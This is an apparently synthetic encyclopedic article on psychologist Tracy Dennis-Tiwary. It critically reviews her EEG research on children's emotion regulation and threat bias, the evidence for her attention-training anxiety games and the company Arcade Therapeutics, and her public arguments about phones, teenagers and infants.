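# The career of Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, psychologist and digital therapeutics founder

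## Training, academic posts and research on emotion

Tracy Dennis-Tiwary is a clinical psychologist and affective neuroscientist (someone who studies the brain to understand emotion) at Hunter College, part of the City University of New York (CUNY). She works mainly on anxiety and on how people manage their emotions. In October 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, appointed her to its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. By then she had taught at Hunter for two decades, co-founded a company that makes therapeutic phone games, and published a book for general readers in defense of anxiety.

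She entered the University of Rochester's Eastman School of Music as an oboist, then switched to psychology and graduated in 1995. At Rochester she worked with Andrew Elliot on approach and avoidance motivation (roughly, what pulls people toward a goal and what makes them back off) and with Dante Cicchetti on child maltreatment.

Dennis-Tiwary earned her doctorate in clinical psychology from Pennsylvania State University, according to her current Hunter College faculty page, *Tracy Dennis-Tiwary*, an earlier one, *Tracy Dennis*, and her profile on CUNY Academic Commons. Some web profiles wrongly list Columbia. The year, 2001, and her adviser, Pamela Cole, are less well sourced because they come from Neurotree's *Tracy A. Dennis, Ph.D*, an entry in a user-edited database of academic family trees. Both details are consistent with the other available information. Cole studies emotional development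 in early childhood, according to Penn State's *Pamela Cole* page, the dissertation was about how children learn self-regulation, and the two women published together for years afterward.

From 2002 to 2004 Dennis-Tiwary did postdoctoral training at New York University's medical school in intervention science, the study of which treatments and prevention programs work. She has been at Hunter since 2004 and is also on the faculty of the CUNY Graduate Center. She published most of her papers up to 2015 as Tracy A. Dennis, so a search under her present surname will miss them.

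Dennis-Tiwary founded and directs the Emotion Regulation Lab at Hunter College. A profile from Roosevelt House, the college's public policy institute, also lists her as co-director of the Stress, Anxiety, and Resilience Research Center. The profile dates from about 2016, judging by the newest paper it lists. *Tracy Dennis-Tiwary PhD*, a biography from 2019 or later by the broadcaster VoiceAmerica, lists her as co-executive director of Hunter's Center for Health Technology.

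### Telling an emotion from its regulation

Emotion regulation, the concept in the lab's name, covers the ways people change which emotions they have, how strong those emotions are and how they act on them. One much-studied form is cognitive reappraisal, which means thinking about a situation differently so that it feels different. In *The Late Positive Potential as a Reliable Neural Marker of Cognitive Reappraisal*, Kennedy and Montreuil (2021) give the example of someone on the way to see a sick pet at the vet's who focuses on the care it is getting and so arrives less upset. Kok, in *Emotion Regulation*, counts Dennis-Tiwary and Cole among the theorists who would also include the changes that an emotion itself causes, in the person who has it or in others. One example is the changes caused by a small child's distress when her mother leaves the room.

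Emotion regulation is hard to identify in a single child. For example, when an experimenter promises a four-year-old a toy but gives her a broken one, she may smile politely because she has controlled a surge of disappointment or because she never cared about the toy. An observer who scores the smile as good regulation assumes the first explanation without evidence, and it is then circular to explain her calm by her good regulation.

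In *Emotion regulation as a scientific construct*, Cole, Martin and Dennis (2004) addressed doubts about whether emotion regulation could be studied scientifically. They drew four methods from studies that gave good grounds for inferring regulation. The first is to measure the emotion and its supposed regulation independently. With the broken toy, that would mean one record of the child's disappointment (a fallen face, a jump in heart rate) and a separate record of what she did about it, such as looking away or asking for another toy. The second is to check the timing, to see whether the disappointment fades after she looks away. The third is to compare contrasting conditions, for instance the same child with a toy that works. The fourth is to use several measures and see whether they agree. The first method matters most, because researchers can't tell whether the disappointment fades after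 the child looks away unless they have measured the two separately. Dennis was already at Hunter when the article came out in March 2004, and it is a good description of what her lab would have to deliver.

Much of the field has still not met that standard. Willner, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of Cognitive Reappraisal From Early Childhood Through Adolescence*, found 118 studies of reappraisal in young people aged 3 to 18, 64% of which relied on self-report questionnaires. A typical item asks whether respondents control their emotions by changing how they think, so the answer doesn't separate the emotion from its regulation. Only five studies combined a questionnaire with a task in which the child had an emotion to regulate.

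### The late positive potential in children

To avoid relying on self-report, the Emotion Regulation Lab records the body's responses while something emotional happens. Hunter College's *Tracy A. Dennis, Ph.D* page lists electroencephalography (EEG), muscle activity, heart rate and behavioral tasks among the lab's tools. In EEG, electrodes on the scalp detect the brain's electrical activity. The response to a single picture is hard to separate from other brain activity, so researchers show many pictures of the same kind, align the recordings to the moment each picture appears, and average them. The result is an event-related potential, the brain's typical response to that kind of picture.

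The late positive potential (LPP) is one such response. It is a slow positive brain wave that starts about 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appears and is larger for more emotionally intense pictures. In adults, it shrinks when an experimenter tells them to reappraise something unpleasant. The LPP is attractive by the 2004 standard because it measures the emotional response without relying on the child's facial expression or self-report, and because the experimenter can change the interpretation while keeping the picture the same.

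In 2009, Dennis and Greg Hajcak published the earliest LPP study of reappraisal in children. They tested 20 children aged 5 to 10, half of them girls. Each child saw an unpleasant picture for two seconds, heard a recorded interpretation lasting five to seven seconds, then saw the picture again for two seconds. The interpretation was either negative or neutral. (In an invented example, a growling dog might be about to bite, or might be playing with its owner.) If the neutral interpretation softened the children's reaction, the LPP during the second viewing should be smaller than after a negative interpretation.

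The brain response was smaller, in the middle portion of the wave, for every group except girls of five and six. Dennis and Hajcak took this as a sign that sensitivity to reappraisal shifts with development. The exception deserves little weight, because the whole sample held ten girls, and only a handful can have been five or six. The finding also rests on a three-way interaction of interpretation, sex and age, which can easily appear by chance among 20 children. The brain measure was also related to mothers' reports of anxious and depressed symptoms, the kind of link to ordinary life that a marker needs.

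Her own lab then had trouble replicating the main effect. DeCicco, Solomon and Dennis (2012) tested 32 children aged 5 to 7 and this time played the story before the picture. Both kinds of story produced a larger wave than a neutral picture with a neutral story, but the wave was no smaller after the reassuring story than after the negative one. Two years later, 26 of the same children, aged 7 to 9, again showed no difference on average, although the reassuring story lowered the wave more in the older ones. In 2019 Sarah Myruski, Dennis-Tiwary and colleagues did find the reduction at ages 5 to 7. They too played the story first, so the order of story and picture cannot be the whole explanation for the earlier failures. But they tested 116 children in the United States and Japan, and some had a parent in the room or heard the story from the parent, which strengthened the effect. Myruski and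 Dennis (2021), in *Biological signatures of emotion regulation flexibility in children*, likewise found that a parent's presence and guidance enhanced the LPP measure but did not affect a measure based on heart rhythm.

Results from other laboratories are also inconsistent. A Chinese group cut the stories to under two seconds and found a large reduction in children of four and five, which suggests that the usual long stories overload a young child's memory. A Belgian group found the reduction at 12 to 15 but not at 8 to 11. Willner and colleagues call the evidence for younger children mixed and note that many of the studies had only 15 to 30 participants. The broad trend that reappraisal has a clearer effect on the brain as children grow up seems reasonably well supported, but the age at which it begins to work seems uncertain.

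Averages also hide differences between children. When Babkirk, Rios and Dennis went back to the 5-to-7-year-olds from the 2012 study, they found that the LPP shrank in some children after a reassuring story and grew in others. The children whose LPP shrank used better strategies two years later when they had to wait for something or cope with a disappointment. This is the best evidence in this line of work that the LPP reflects something about how children regulate emotion outside EEG recordings, though the evidence is about groups of children.

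The same reading is very hard to interpret for a single child. If her wave grows after the reassuring story, she may be bad at reappraisal, she may have lost the thread of a seven-second recording, or she may be one of the children who, as Babkirk and her co-authors suggested, can reappraise in familiar surroundings but not in a strange laboratory. A large wave also does not identify the emotion, because pleasant pictures enlarge it too. Asking the child does not settle the matter either. In the Belgian study, the younger children reported more relief from reappraisal than the teenagers did, although there was less sign of it in their brain recordings, possibly because they gave the answer they thought the adults wanted.

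Kennedy and Montreuil's deeper objection is that in every study they reviewed, the experimenter or a parent supplied the reappraisal. A smaller LPP therefore shows that a child responds to a comforting account from an adult, but not whether she could come up with one herself. They add that children in the 2009 study saw the picture before the story began, so they were already feeling the emotion, whereas reappraisal is usually defined as happening before an emotion takes hold. The experiments do about half of what the four methods of 2004 call for. They measure the emotional response separately and compare conditions well, but researchers still have to infer the child's own regulation. A clinician could not use the LPP to decide whether a particular child regulates her emotions well.

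### Threat bias

The lab also used EEG to study anxiety more directly. In 2013, O'Toole, Berthod, DeCicco and Dennis reported that an early brain response to angry faces predicted anxiety in typically developing children over two years. The study was part of research on threat bias, a tendency to pay more attention to threatening things, such as angry faces, than to neutral ones. This tendency is linked to anxiety.

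The standard measure of attentional bias toward threat is the dot-probe task. Two pictures, one threatening (such as an angry face) and one neutral, appear briefly together, then a target replaces one of them. A person who responds faster when the target replaces the threatening picture was presumably already attending to it. *Anxiety, Cognitive Biases, and Evaluative Conditioning* cites a meta-analysis of more than 170 studies in which anxious people showed more bias toward briefly shown threats than others did, by a little under half a standard deviation.

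But a group of very different people can produce an average of that size. Zvielli, Bernstein and Koster (2014), in *Dynamics of Attentional Bias to Threat in Anxious Adults*, gave the dot-probe task to 106 adults with high trait anxiety, using images of angry faces, attacking dogs, attacking snakes, pointed weapons and violent scenes. They found that 34% of participants attended toward threat, 20.8% attended away from it, and another 34% attended toward some kinds of threat and away from others. Averaging across such a group cancels out much of the bias, so a researcher may conclude that these anxious people have hardly any.

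Dennis-Tiwary published a trial of an attention-training phone game in 2014. In *A Critical Review of Attentional Threat Bias*, Roy, Dennis and Warner (2015) suggested that the field might need to "take a step back" from developing treatments and work on measuring the bias properly, especially in children.

In the 2019 review *Heterogeneity of the Anxiety-Related Attention Bias*, Dennis-Tiwary, Amy Roy, Samantha Denefrio and Sarah Myruski argue that existing accounts cannot explain the many contradictory and null findings because researchers have treated threat bias as one thing. They propose several subtypes, which depend on how well a person tells threat from safety and how well they can deliberately direct their attention, an ability psychologists call cognitive control. These differences could distort dot-probe scores. Someone who reads neutral faces as hostile might treat both pictures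 as dangerous and show no preference for either, despite being on guard. Someone else might notice an angry face no sooner than other people do but then be unable to turn their attention away.

The review presents this as a working model, but poor measurement could also explain the inconsistent findings. A dot-probe score is the difference between two reaction times, and small differences are noisy. Basanovic (2024), in *Attentional biases to signals of negative information*, notes that the usual picture-based measures appear to have poor reliability, meaning that a person's score may not hold steady from one measurement to the next. If so, some people who seem to look away from threat may just have had an unusual session. Zvielli and colleagues checked that differences in the variability of people's reaction times could not account for their pattern, which addresses part of this concern.

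Dennis-Tiwary's group first tested the model in an EEG study, which Wong, Davis and colleagues (2020) presented as a conference poster, *Anxiety-Related Attention Bias Heterogeneity Is Predicted By Individual Differences in Threat-Safety Discrimination*. They reported that the proposed abilities predict the form a person's bias takes. A poster from the laboratory that proposed the model is weak support. The evidence would be stronger if an independent group sorted anxious people into the subtypes, retested them a few weeks later, and found most of them in the same subtype.

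## Attention-training games and the company built on them

If anxious people pay too much attention to threats, training them to look elsewhere might make them less anxious. Attention bias modification (ABM) is a repetitive computer exercise designed to do this. Dennis-Tiwary turned the exercise into a phone game, tested it in a series of small trials, and in 2019 co-founded a company to develop such games. The results of her own trials mostly favor the games, but larger studies and reviews by other researchers are much less encouraging about this kind of training.

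### From the dot-probe task to a phone game

Most ABM uses an altered version of the dot-probe task, a reaction-time test of threat bias. *Mobile Attention Bias Modification Training Is a Digital Health Solution* (Charvet, George and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that Dennis-Tiwary's group uses. Two faces appear for half a second, then an arrow replaces one of them, and the participant presses a key to show whether it points left or right. When one face is angry and the other neutral, the arrow is equally likely to replace either. A full run has 120 trials, 40 of which show two neutral faces.

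The threat bias score is the average reaction time when the arrow replaces the neutral face, minus the average when it replaces the angry face. If a participant averaged 540 milliseconds in the first case and 525 in the second, her score would be 15 milliseconds, which would suggest that her attention was already on the angry face. A score of zero would mean no preference, and a negative score would mean that she tends to look away from threat.

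The trials with two neutral faces help to explain the 15-millisecond difference. If she averages 532 milliseconds on those trials, she is 7 milliseconds faster than that when the arrow lands on an angry face and 8 milliseconds slower when it lands on the neutral face paired with it. Researchers interpret the 7 as vigilance (noticing threat quickly) and the 8 as difficulty disengaging (trouble turning away from it).

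Training uses the same display, but the target replaces the harmless face on 80 to 100% of trials, according to Chelliah and Robinson's *Efficacy of attention bias modification via smartphones in a large population sample* (2022). Looking at the harmless face helps participants because the target will probably appear there, and hundreds of trials are meant to build a habit that carries over to everyday life. In sham training, the target replaces either face equally often. Sham participants do the same work and may have the same hopes of getting better, so the effect of the training itself can only be measured by comparing the two groups.

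The exercise is also dull, a problem for a treatment that people have to repeat. Personal Zen, the first game based on Dennis-Tiwary's research, replaces the photographs with two cartoon sprites, one angry and one neutral or mildly pleasant. They appear for half a second and then burrow into a field. One leaves a trail of rustling grass, which the player traces with a finger. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mental Health On The Go*, the trail always follows the harmless sprite in the active version, while in the placebo version it is just as likely to follow the angry one. Players earn jewels for speed and accuracy. *Gamified Cognitive Bias Modification Interventions for Psychiatric Disorders* (Zhang, Ying and colleagues, 2018) lists a gold jewel and a high note for the best tracing, and a red jewel and a low note for the worst.

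### The early trials

In *There's an App for That*, Dennis, Dunn and colleagues describe an early pilot with mixed results. Compared with placebo, 40 minutes of play improved people's ability to disengage from threat, whereas 20 minutes lowered their anxiety.

The main early trial was Dennis and O'Toole's *Mental Health on the Go* (2014). Its 78 participants were adults aged 18 to 50 who scored high on trait anxiety, a person's general tendency to be anxious. They came from an introductory psychology course at a New York university, according to MobiHealthNews' *Playing this mobile game for 25 minutes may reduce anxiety*. Each had a single session of the active game or the placebo game. Some played for 45 minutes, and others played for 25 minutes and rested for 20 to keep the sessions the same length. Dennis and O'Toole measured anxiety, mood and threat bias before and after. For threat bias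 they used the ordinary dot-probe task, so an improvement could not simply reflect practice at the game.

After playing, the participants gave a short speech on camera. Those who had played the active game showed less nervous behavior and speech in the recordings and reported fewer negative feelings afterwards, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Reducing Anxiety With a Smartphone App*. The benefit appeared even after 25 minutes of play, but only the 45-minute version reduced threat bias.

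If the game works by reducing threat bias, the 25-minute players should not have become calmer without a change in bias. Their bias may have changed too little for the dot-probe task to detect, or the game may have calmed them in some other way. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations, partly because each of its four groups had only about 19 people. It also measured effects within a single laboratory visit, in people without a diagnosed anxiety disorder.

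Four further studies by Dennis-Tiwary and her collaborators used the same app:

- Dennis-Tiwary, Egan and colleagues (2016) gave 42 trait-anxious adults one session of active or placebo training. The active group did better on a stressful task, but only among women.
- In a placebo-controlled trial published in 2017, 29 pregnant women used the app for a month. The active game reduced their anxiety and their cortisol response to stress, according to a summary in Myruski, Cho and colleagues (2021), *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) Augments the Effects of Gamified, Mobile Attention*.
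- Charvet and colleagues had 35 young people with multiple sclerosis play for a month. Anxiety and negative mood fell, but there was no control group, and the participants had on average shown no bias toward threat to begin with.
- Myruski and colleagues gave 38 adults the active game together with either real or sham electrical stimulation of the brain. Real stimulation improved disengagement from threat but made no significant difference to anxiety.

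The brain-stimulation study also showed how unreliable dot-probe threat bias scores are. Myruski and colleagues calculated each person's scores separately from the odd and even trials of the same session. Average reaction times from the two halves correlated at 0.96 or higher, which is nearly perfect, while the threat bias scores correlated at 0.06, which is almost no relationship. The averages agree because people who are slow in one half are also slow in the other. Subtracting one average from another to get the bias score removes this general speed and leaves mostly chance variation. Conclusions about whether the game changes threat bias, including the 2014 result for 45 minutes, depend on this kind of score.

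Zhang and colleagues reviewed games of this type in 2018 and found four controlled studies. The two that reported that the game worked both came from Dennis-Tiwary's group and used the same app.

### The social anxiety trial

The strongest evidence for her games is a trial in people with a clinical level of symptoms. De Rutte, Myruski and colleagues (2025) tested the method behind StarStarter, the later of the two games, in *A randomized clinical trial investigating the clinical impact of a game-based digital therapeutic*. Dennis-Tiwary was the senior author. Between June 2022 and June 2023, the team enrolled 104 adults with elevated symptoms of social anxiety disorder, a strong and lasting fear of being judged by others. Their average age was 38, and 79 were women. The team randomly assigned 54 to the active game and 50 to a sham version for four weeks. The main analysis included all 104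 participants, even the 11 who did not complete the trial as planned.

The outcome measure was the Liebowitz scale, which rates fear and avoidance of social situations from 0 to 144. Scores fell by an average of 29.7 points in the active group. They fell by about half as much, 14.6 points, in the sham group, whose game did not train attention.

The difference between the groups is 15.1 points. To judge its size, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results spread around the average. The changes had standard deviations of 23.68 points in the active group and 21.52 in the sham group. Pooling these, with each group weighted by its size, gives

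√[(53 × 23.68² + 49 × 21.52²) / 102] ≈ 22.7.

The effect size, Cohen's d, is then 15.1 / 22.7 ≈ 0.67, which matches the published figure. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one. With groups of this size the estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a true advantage of about 6 to 24 points.

De Rutte and colleagues also report that the two groups did not differ significantly at any single time point. This is compatible with a significant difference in how much the groups changed. Suppose, with invented averages, that the active group went from 90 to 60 and the sham group from 82.5 to 67.5. The active group improved by 15 points more, yet the groups were only 7.5 points apart at the start and, in the other direction, at the end. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 7.5-point gap between groups this small could easily be due to chance.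 The difference in change can still be significant because comparing each person with her own baseline removes lasting differences between people.

The invented example probably resembles what happened. If the groups had started with equal scores, the active group would have finished about 15 points lower. For a gap that large to miss the usual threshold of significance, the final scores would have needed a standard deviation of nearly 39 points, which is very wide for this scale. More likely, the active group started with somewhat worse symptoms. That would weaken the result, because people who start with extreme scores tend to move back toward the average whatever treatment they get. Adjusting for starting scores would show how much of the advantage remains.

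The trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effects of Therapeutic Mobile Game on Anxiety*, also lists planned follow-ups at 6 and 12 months. The published advantage covers only the four weeks of treatment, and a treatment for a long-lasting disorder needs to help for longer.

### Evidence from other research groups

The largest test of ABM on phones used a different app, a commercial one called Peak. Chelliah and Robinson, of University College London, randomly assigned 153,385 Peak users to active or sham versions of two exercises. One was a dot-probe task with cartoon faces, and its active version always placed the target where the positive face had been. The other was a visual search task that had users find the one happy face in a grid of negative ones. The researchers asked for one short session a day for at least 15 days.

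Visual search training improved mood by less than half a point on a scale from −40 to +40 (d = 0.05), and dot-probe training did not improve it. Over the first two ratings, users of the visual search training did not improve significantly more than those who did the sham search. Among the few who gave six ratings, mood improved more with the active search than with the sham.

Defenders of Dennis-Tiwary's games could reasonably reply that the Peak users had not been selected for anxiety, so many may have had no bias to correct and little distress to relieve. The study measured general mood, and only 22,933 people, 15% of those randomized, rated theirs twice. Chelliah and Robinson raise several of these points themselves, and add that their face drawings may have been too simple. A coding mistake also kept them from calculating bias scores, so they could not check whether the training had shifted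 anyone's attention.

The reply has limits. When Chelliah and Robinson looked separately at dot-probe users who had started in a negative mood, the active version still did no better than the sham, although this comparison was small. They also cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) in which dot-probe training reduced anxiety when people did it in a clinic (d = 0.34) but not at home (d = −0.10), where people play Personal Zen and StarStarter.

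*Combining Unguided Web-Based Attentional Bias Modification and Affective Working Memory Training* (2025) reports a later trial that did select people for anxiety. The 433 participants, all adults with high trait anxiety, did active or control versions of a visual search exercise and a memory exercise. The active search training reduced attention bias more than its control did, but anxiety fell over time regardless of which training people received. The trial used web-based visual search, so it does not test Dennis-Tiwary's game directly, but it weakens the idea that ABM fails in large trials only because the participants are not anxious.

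Reviews of the field show a similar pattern. *Smartphone-Delivered Attentional Bias Modification Training for Mental Health* (Banire, Orr and colleagues, 2024) pooled phone-based studies, including several of Dennis-Tiwary's. Symptoms fell by 0.18 standard deviations after active training and by 0.38 after placebo training. Attention bias fell only with active training. Banire and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training have value, but a placebo that does at least as well as the treatment is normally evidence against the treatment. The figures are rough because they compare people before and after training and because results varied widely between studies.

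The most relevant review for StarStarter is Kennett, Chiocchia and colleagues (2026), *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, which covers randomized trials found up to October 2025. Attention training beat its sham version by 0.18 standard deviations, with a margin of error running from a slight disadvantage to a benefit of 0.41. The reviewers had set 0.24 as the smallest effect that would matter to patients. Training people to look *toward* threat did about as well, at 0.17, though with a wider margin of error. If ABM worked by drawing attention away from threat, training in the opposite direction should not help. Kennett and colleagues suggest that doing an attention task with socially relevant material may itself relieve anxiety, regardless of where the task directs attention.

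Against this background, the effect of 0.67 in the StarStarter trial is probably too high. A single trial of 104 people, run by the game's developers and probably with uneven starting scores, is not enough to establish that four weeks of an engaging game works better than the older computer exercises, though it may. A larger trial by an independent team, with a sham game and a follow-up of several months, would be a fair test.

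### Wise Therapeutics, Arcade Therapeutics and StarStarter

Dennis-Tiwary and Raj Amin founded the company in 2019 as Wise Therapeutics, and it later became Arcade Therapeutics. Her research on the game predates the company, and the National Institute of Mental Health and another federal health institute supported the 2014 trial. By the time of the social anxiety trial, the academic and commercial work overlapped. DecenTrialz's *Effects of Therapeutic Mobile Game on Anxiety*, a copy of that trial's registration, lists Hunter College as the lead sponsor, Arcade as the collaborating sponsor, and the game as "ABM-01."

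Arcade has sold StarStarter without clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), under a policy called enforcement discretion. Clearance usually means that the FDA has reviewed a medical device and found it about as safe and effective as one already legally on the market. Under enforcement discretion, the FDA chooses not to enforce some of its requirements for certain products it considers low-risk. The maker may then sell the product without that review, so its presence on the market does not mean that the FDA has found it effective.

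In a statement reproduced by Patsnap Synapse, Dennis-Tiwary, as Arcade's chief science officer, said the company was on the "path toward FDA submission of StarStarter Rx" for social anxiety. A submission is a request for review, so the statement does not mean the game had clearance.

Arcade has also advertised a figure of 90% for improvement with StarStarter. Its meaning depends on what counts as improvement and how many people improve with a sham game. As a rough estimate from the 2025 trial, if changes in symptom scores followed a bell curve, about 90% of the active group and 75% of the sham group would have improved by some amount, however small. On that definition, the training itself would account for improvement in roughly 14 out of every 100 people.

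Dennis-Tiwary has a financial interest in how people read these results. In the 2021 multiple sclerosis paper she disclosed that she held equity in Wise Therapeutics and that intellectual property connected with the work was under patent review. The same paper describes the app as "an effective delivery system for ABMT" (ABM training), a generous reading of a few small trials, nearly all from her own group. The social anxiety trial used random assignment, a sham game and an analysis that kept everyone who enrolled. These safeguards against bias make its result more credible than the earlier ones, but people with a stake in the product still designed the study and chose how to present it.

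## Public arguments about anxiety, phones and children

In her writing for general readers, Dennis-Tiwary, who makes phone games, has disputed the idea that phones are the root cause of teenagers' troubles. In a *New York Times* essay of July 2018, she argued that teenagers may be turning to their phones because they are anxious, so taking the phones away will not cure their anxiety. In her 2022 book, *Future Tense*, she argued that anxiety is a useful emotion and that people cope with it worse when they treat all of it as a disease. Her best-known research on screens is about the effect of mothers' phone use on babies.

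### The 2018 essay

The essay's headline was "Taking Away the Phone Won't Solve Our Teenagers' Problems." Ten months earlier, the psychologist Jean Twenge had argued in *The Atlantic* that smartphones were the most likely cause of a sudden decline in teenagers' mental health after 2012. Dennis-Tiwary suggested that poor mental health might instead be leading teenagers to use their phones more.

Hunter College's *Dr. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary Publishes 'Most-Read' Op-Ed in Sunday New York Times* gives her main argument. Teenagers struggle with anxiety more than with any other problem, and perhaps more than ever before. Anxious people try to escape what frightens them, and phones are "the ultimate escape machines." Heavy phone use may therefore result from anxiety, in which case a teenager who loses her phone will still be anxious. Dennis-Tiwary wanted money spent on making phones less addictive,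 but more money spent on anxiety itself.

Twenge would accept the first step, and psychologists have long known that anxious people avoid what they fear. Applying this to teenagers' phone habits is conjecture, and Dennis-Tiwary presented it that way, writing only that there was "a good chance" it was true.

Even if it is true, phones could still make anxiety worse. A girl who dreads a party and spends the evening on her phone instead feels better that night, but she gets no practice at parties, and the next invitation may frighten her more. Dennis-Tiwary herself wrote in 2022 that avoiding anxiety always makes it worse. By that reasoning, phones should add to teenage anxiety by making avoidance easier, and taking them away might help somewhat without being a cure.

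### The case against phones

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt makes the fullest case that phones are a main cause of the rise in anxiety and depression among young people. He relies heavily on timing. He told the World Economic Forum that teenagers in 2010 had flip phones, which they used to call and text friends they still saw in person. By 2015 they had smartphones with front-facing cameras and addictive social media. Depression and anxiety among young Americans rose by more than 50% after 2010, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's account of the book. Haidt adds that rates changed much less among people over 30 and that other rich countries saw similar trends, which would make a purely American cause unlikely. In *We Don't Have to Give In to the Smartphones*, Haidt, Johnson and Rausch (2025) put teenagers' average use of social media apps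 at five hours a day.

Twenge and Haidt also argued in 2021, in a passage quoted in Education Next's *Take Away Their Cellphones*, that smartphones changed daily life even for people who don't own one. If so, studies that compare heavy and light users will miss much of the harm. For example, if classmates stop meeting after school because of phones, a girl without one may be as lonely as a girl who spends all evening on hers, and comparing the two would show no effect.

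The developmental psychologist Candice Odgers reviewed the book for *Nature* and concluded that the scientific evidence was against it. Odgers (2024) cites an analysis of 72 countries that found no consistent association between well-being and the spread of social media. She also cites the largest long-term study of adolescent brain development in the United States, which found no drastic changes associated with digital technology. Like Dennis-Tiwary, she suggests that being troubled may lead teenagers to use social media more.

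Haidt replies that he and his colleague Zach Rausch have collected many experiments, most of which support him. Andrew Przybylski of Oxford University calls this "vote counting" in Platformer's *Inside the debate over The Anxious Generation* and argues that three large, careful studies can outweigh 19 others. The trend is also somewhat uncertain. David Wallace-Wells pointed out in the *New York Times* that new screening guidelines in 2011 and a change in how hospitals coded injuries in 2015 could explain part of the rise in recorded self-harm.

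Haidt's timing argument gives a good reason to suspect phones, but it does not establish them as the main cause. A national average for well-being, however, could easily hide harm to teenage girls, the group he worries about most. Weak associations do not help Dennis-Tiwary much either. If anxiety drives teenagers to their phones, the more anxious ones should use them more, so finding no link would count against her explanation as well as his. A better test would follow the same teenagers for several years to see whether anxiety or phone use tends to rise first, though each may well increase the other.

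Dennis-Tiwary reviewed Haidt's book for the *New York Times*. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Jonathan Haidt’s New Book Confronts Gen Z Anxiety* (2024), she discusses his argument that overprotected children miss the challenges that would make them stronger. She calls fewer hospital visits and teenage pregnancies "obvious wins" but adds that less risk-taking could stunt independence. She and Haidt both describe children as "antifragile", the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb's word for things that grow stronger under strain.

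### School phone bans

Michigan Public (2026) reports that Haidt's campaign has helped produce laws limiting phones in schools in many US states. The Digital Wellness Lab objects that such bans are a band-aid because they do not address the underlying problems or teach young people to regulate their own use. This objection is close to Dennis-Tiwary's view, but it is an opinion and not the result of testing a ban.

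Victoria Goodyear and colleagues published a more direct comparison in 2025. Among 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English schools, they found no difference in mental well-being between schools that restricted recreational phone use and schools that allowed it. This fits the headline of the 2018 essay. But pupils at the restrictive schools did not spend less time on their phones overall, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of cutting phone time. Haidt wants a much larger change, with parents delaying smartphones until high school and social media until 16. The study was also observational, and schools with stricter rules may differ in other ways.

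In *Parents & Kids Working Together to be Better Digital Citizens*, a Tamma Capital podcast episode, Dennis-Tiwary recommends that parents ask children what they get out of their devices and what they give up for them.

### Mothers' phones and the still-face experiment

Her main study of screens adapted the still-face procedure, which the psychologist Edward Tronick and his colleagues introduced in the 1970s. A parent plays with a baby, then stops responding and keeps a blank face for a couple of minutes, then plays again. Babies usually smile less and fuss more during the blank period, and some of the upset continues after play resumes.

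In *Digital disruption?* (2018), Sarah Myruski, Dennis-Tiwary and colleagues had mothers use a phone or other mobile device instead of showing a blank face. Fifty children aged 7 to 24 months took part with their mothers. During the middle phase, each mother attended only to her device and left the child to play. Observers recorded the children's positive and negative emotion, play with toys, engagement with their mothers, bids for attention and exploration of the room. The mothers also reported how much they normally used devices and described their children's temperament.

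While their mothers used the device, the children showed more distress and less positive emotion than during free play, and they made the most bids for attention. Children whose mothers reported heavier everyday use showed less positive emotion during the device phase and recovered less well at the reunion, even after the researchers controlled for temperament.

In Hunter College's *Moms and Dads, Put Down Your Mobile Phones!*, Dennis-Tiwary said that infants "explored less" during device use than in the other two phases. The paper's results only partly support this. Children played less with toys during device use than during free play, but they explored the room more than during the reunion.

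The experiment is good evidence that babies notice and dislike it when their mother suddenly turns her attention to a phone. It is much weaker evidence that the phone itself causes the distress, because no mother in the study ignored her child for a book or a conversation. In a later experiment, described in *Just a second, mommy's here* (2025), researchers randomly assigned mothers of 10-month-olds to answer messages on a phone, answer an experimenter's questions in person, or play without interruption. Both interruptions raised the babies' heart rates and negative emotion, but the phone raised negative emotion more.

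Ordinary phone use is also a less complete interruption than a still face, because a mother checking a message may look up, talk or put a hand on her child. Mothers in the 2025 study could respond in these ways, and when children showed more negative emotion, their mothers used the phone for less time and did more to stay in contact. At home, a baby's protest can therefore end the interruption, whereas mothers in the still-face procedure are told not to respond.

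The finding about everyday use is the most relevant to family life, but it is a correlation based on mothers' estimates of their own habits. Heavy phone use might make babies slower to recover, or mothers might use their phones more when their babies are hard to settle, in ways that a temperament questionnaire does not fully capture. Stress or lack of help at home could affect both phone use and recovery. To learn which explanation is right and whether any effect lasts, researchers would have to measure phone use directly and follow the children for years, rather than observe a few minutes of distress in a laboratory.

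More recent work has extended the procedure without closing that gap. *Maternal technoference decreases brain-to-brain synchrony during mother-infant interaction* (2026) reports that phone interruptions reduced the synchrony between mothers' and babies' brain activity. The mothers were again told to be completely unresponsive, this time for two two-minute periods. In a 2024 poster from Hunter, *The Impact of Maternal Smartphone Use on Infant Positive Behaviors*, Weschke found that the positive behavior of 83 infants across the phases varied with their families' socioeconomic status, so an average may not describe every family well.

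The babies in these studies react to losing a parent's attention. The 2018 essay is about what teenagers look for on their own phones, so the studies are not directly relevant to it.

### Broadcasting, column and consulting

In May 2019 ABC restaged the experiment for a two-hour special presented by Diane Sawyer. Parents scrolled through their phones for two minutes while their children played nearby. One two-year-old asked for his mother's attention at least seven times, according to 6abc's *ScreenTime* (2019), and another child sat down and waited. Dennis-Tiwary said the point was to remind parents what matters rather than to make them feel guilty, and that face-to-face time "is not just the icing on the cake, it is the cake." The demonstration was vivid, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence because it involved only a few children.

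She was a consultant to ABC News at the time, and her media work from 2017 to 2021 also included NBCUniversal. Her profile at The Conversation mentions a project on "Growing Kind Children" for the television channel Universal Kids. Since 2017 she has written a *Psychology Today* column on emotions, "More Than a Feeling," and she also has a blog about technology and well-being, "Psyche's Circuitry." Between 2017 and 2019 she advised New York City's public schools. In 2020 she advised the New York branch of the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a patient advocacy group, and became a research adviser to the Global Day of Unplugging, which encourages people to put their devices away for a day.

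### *Future Tense* and the uses of anxiety

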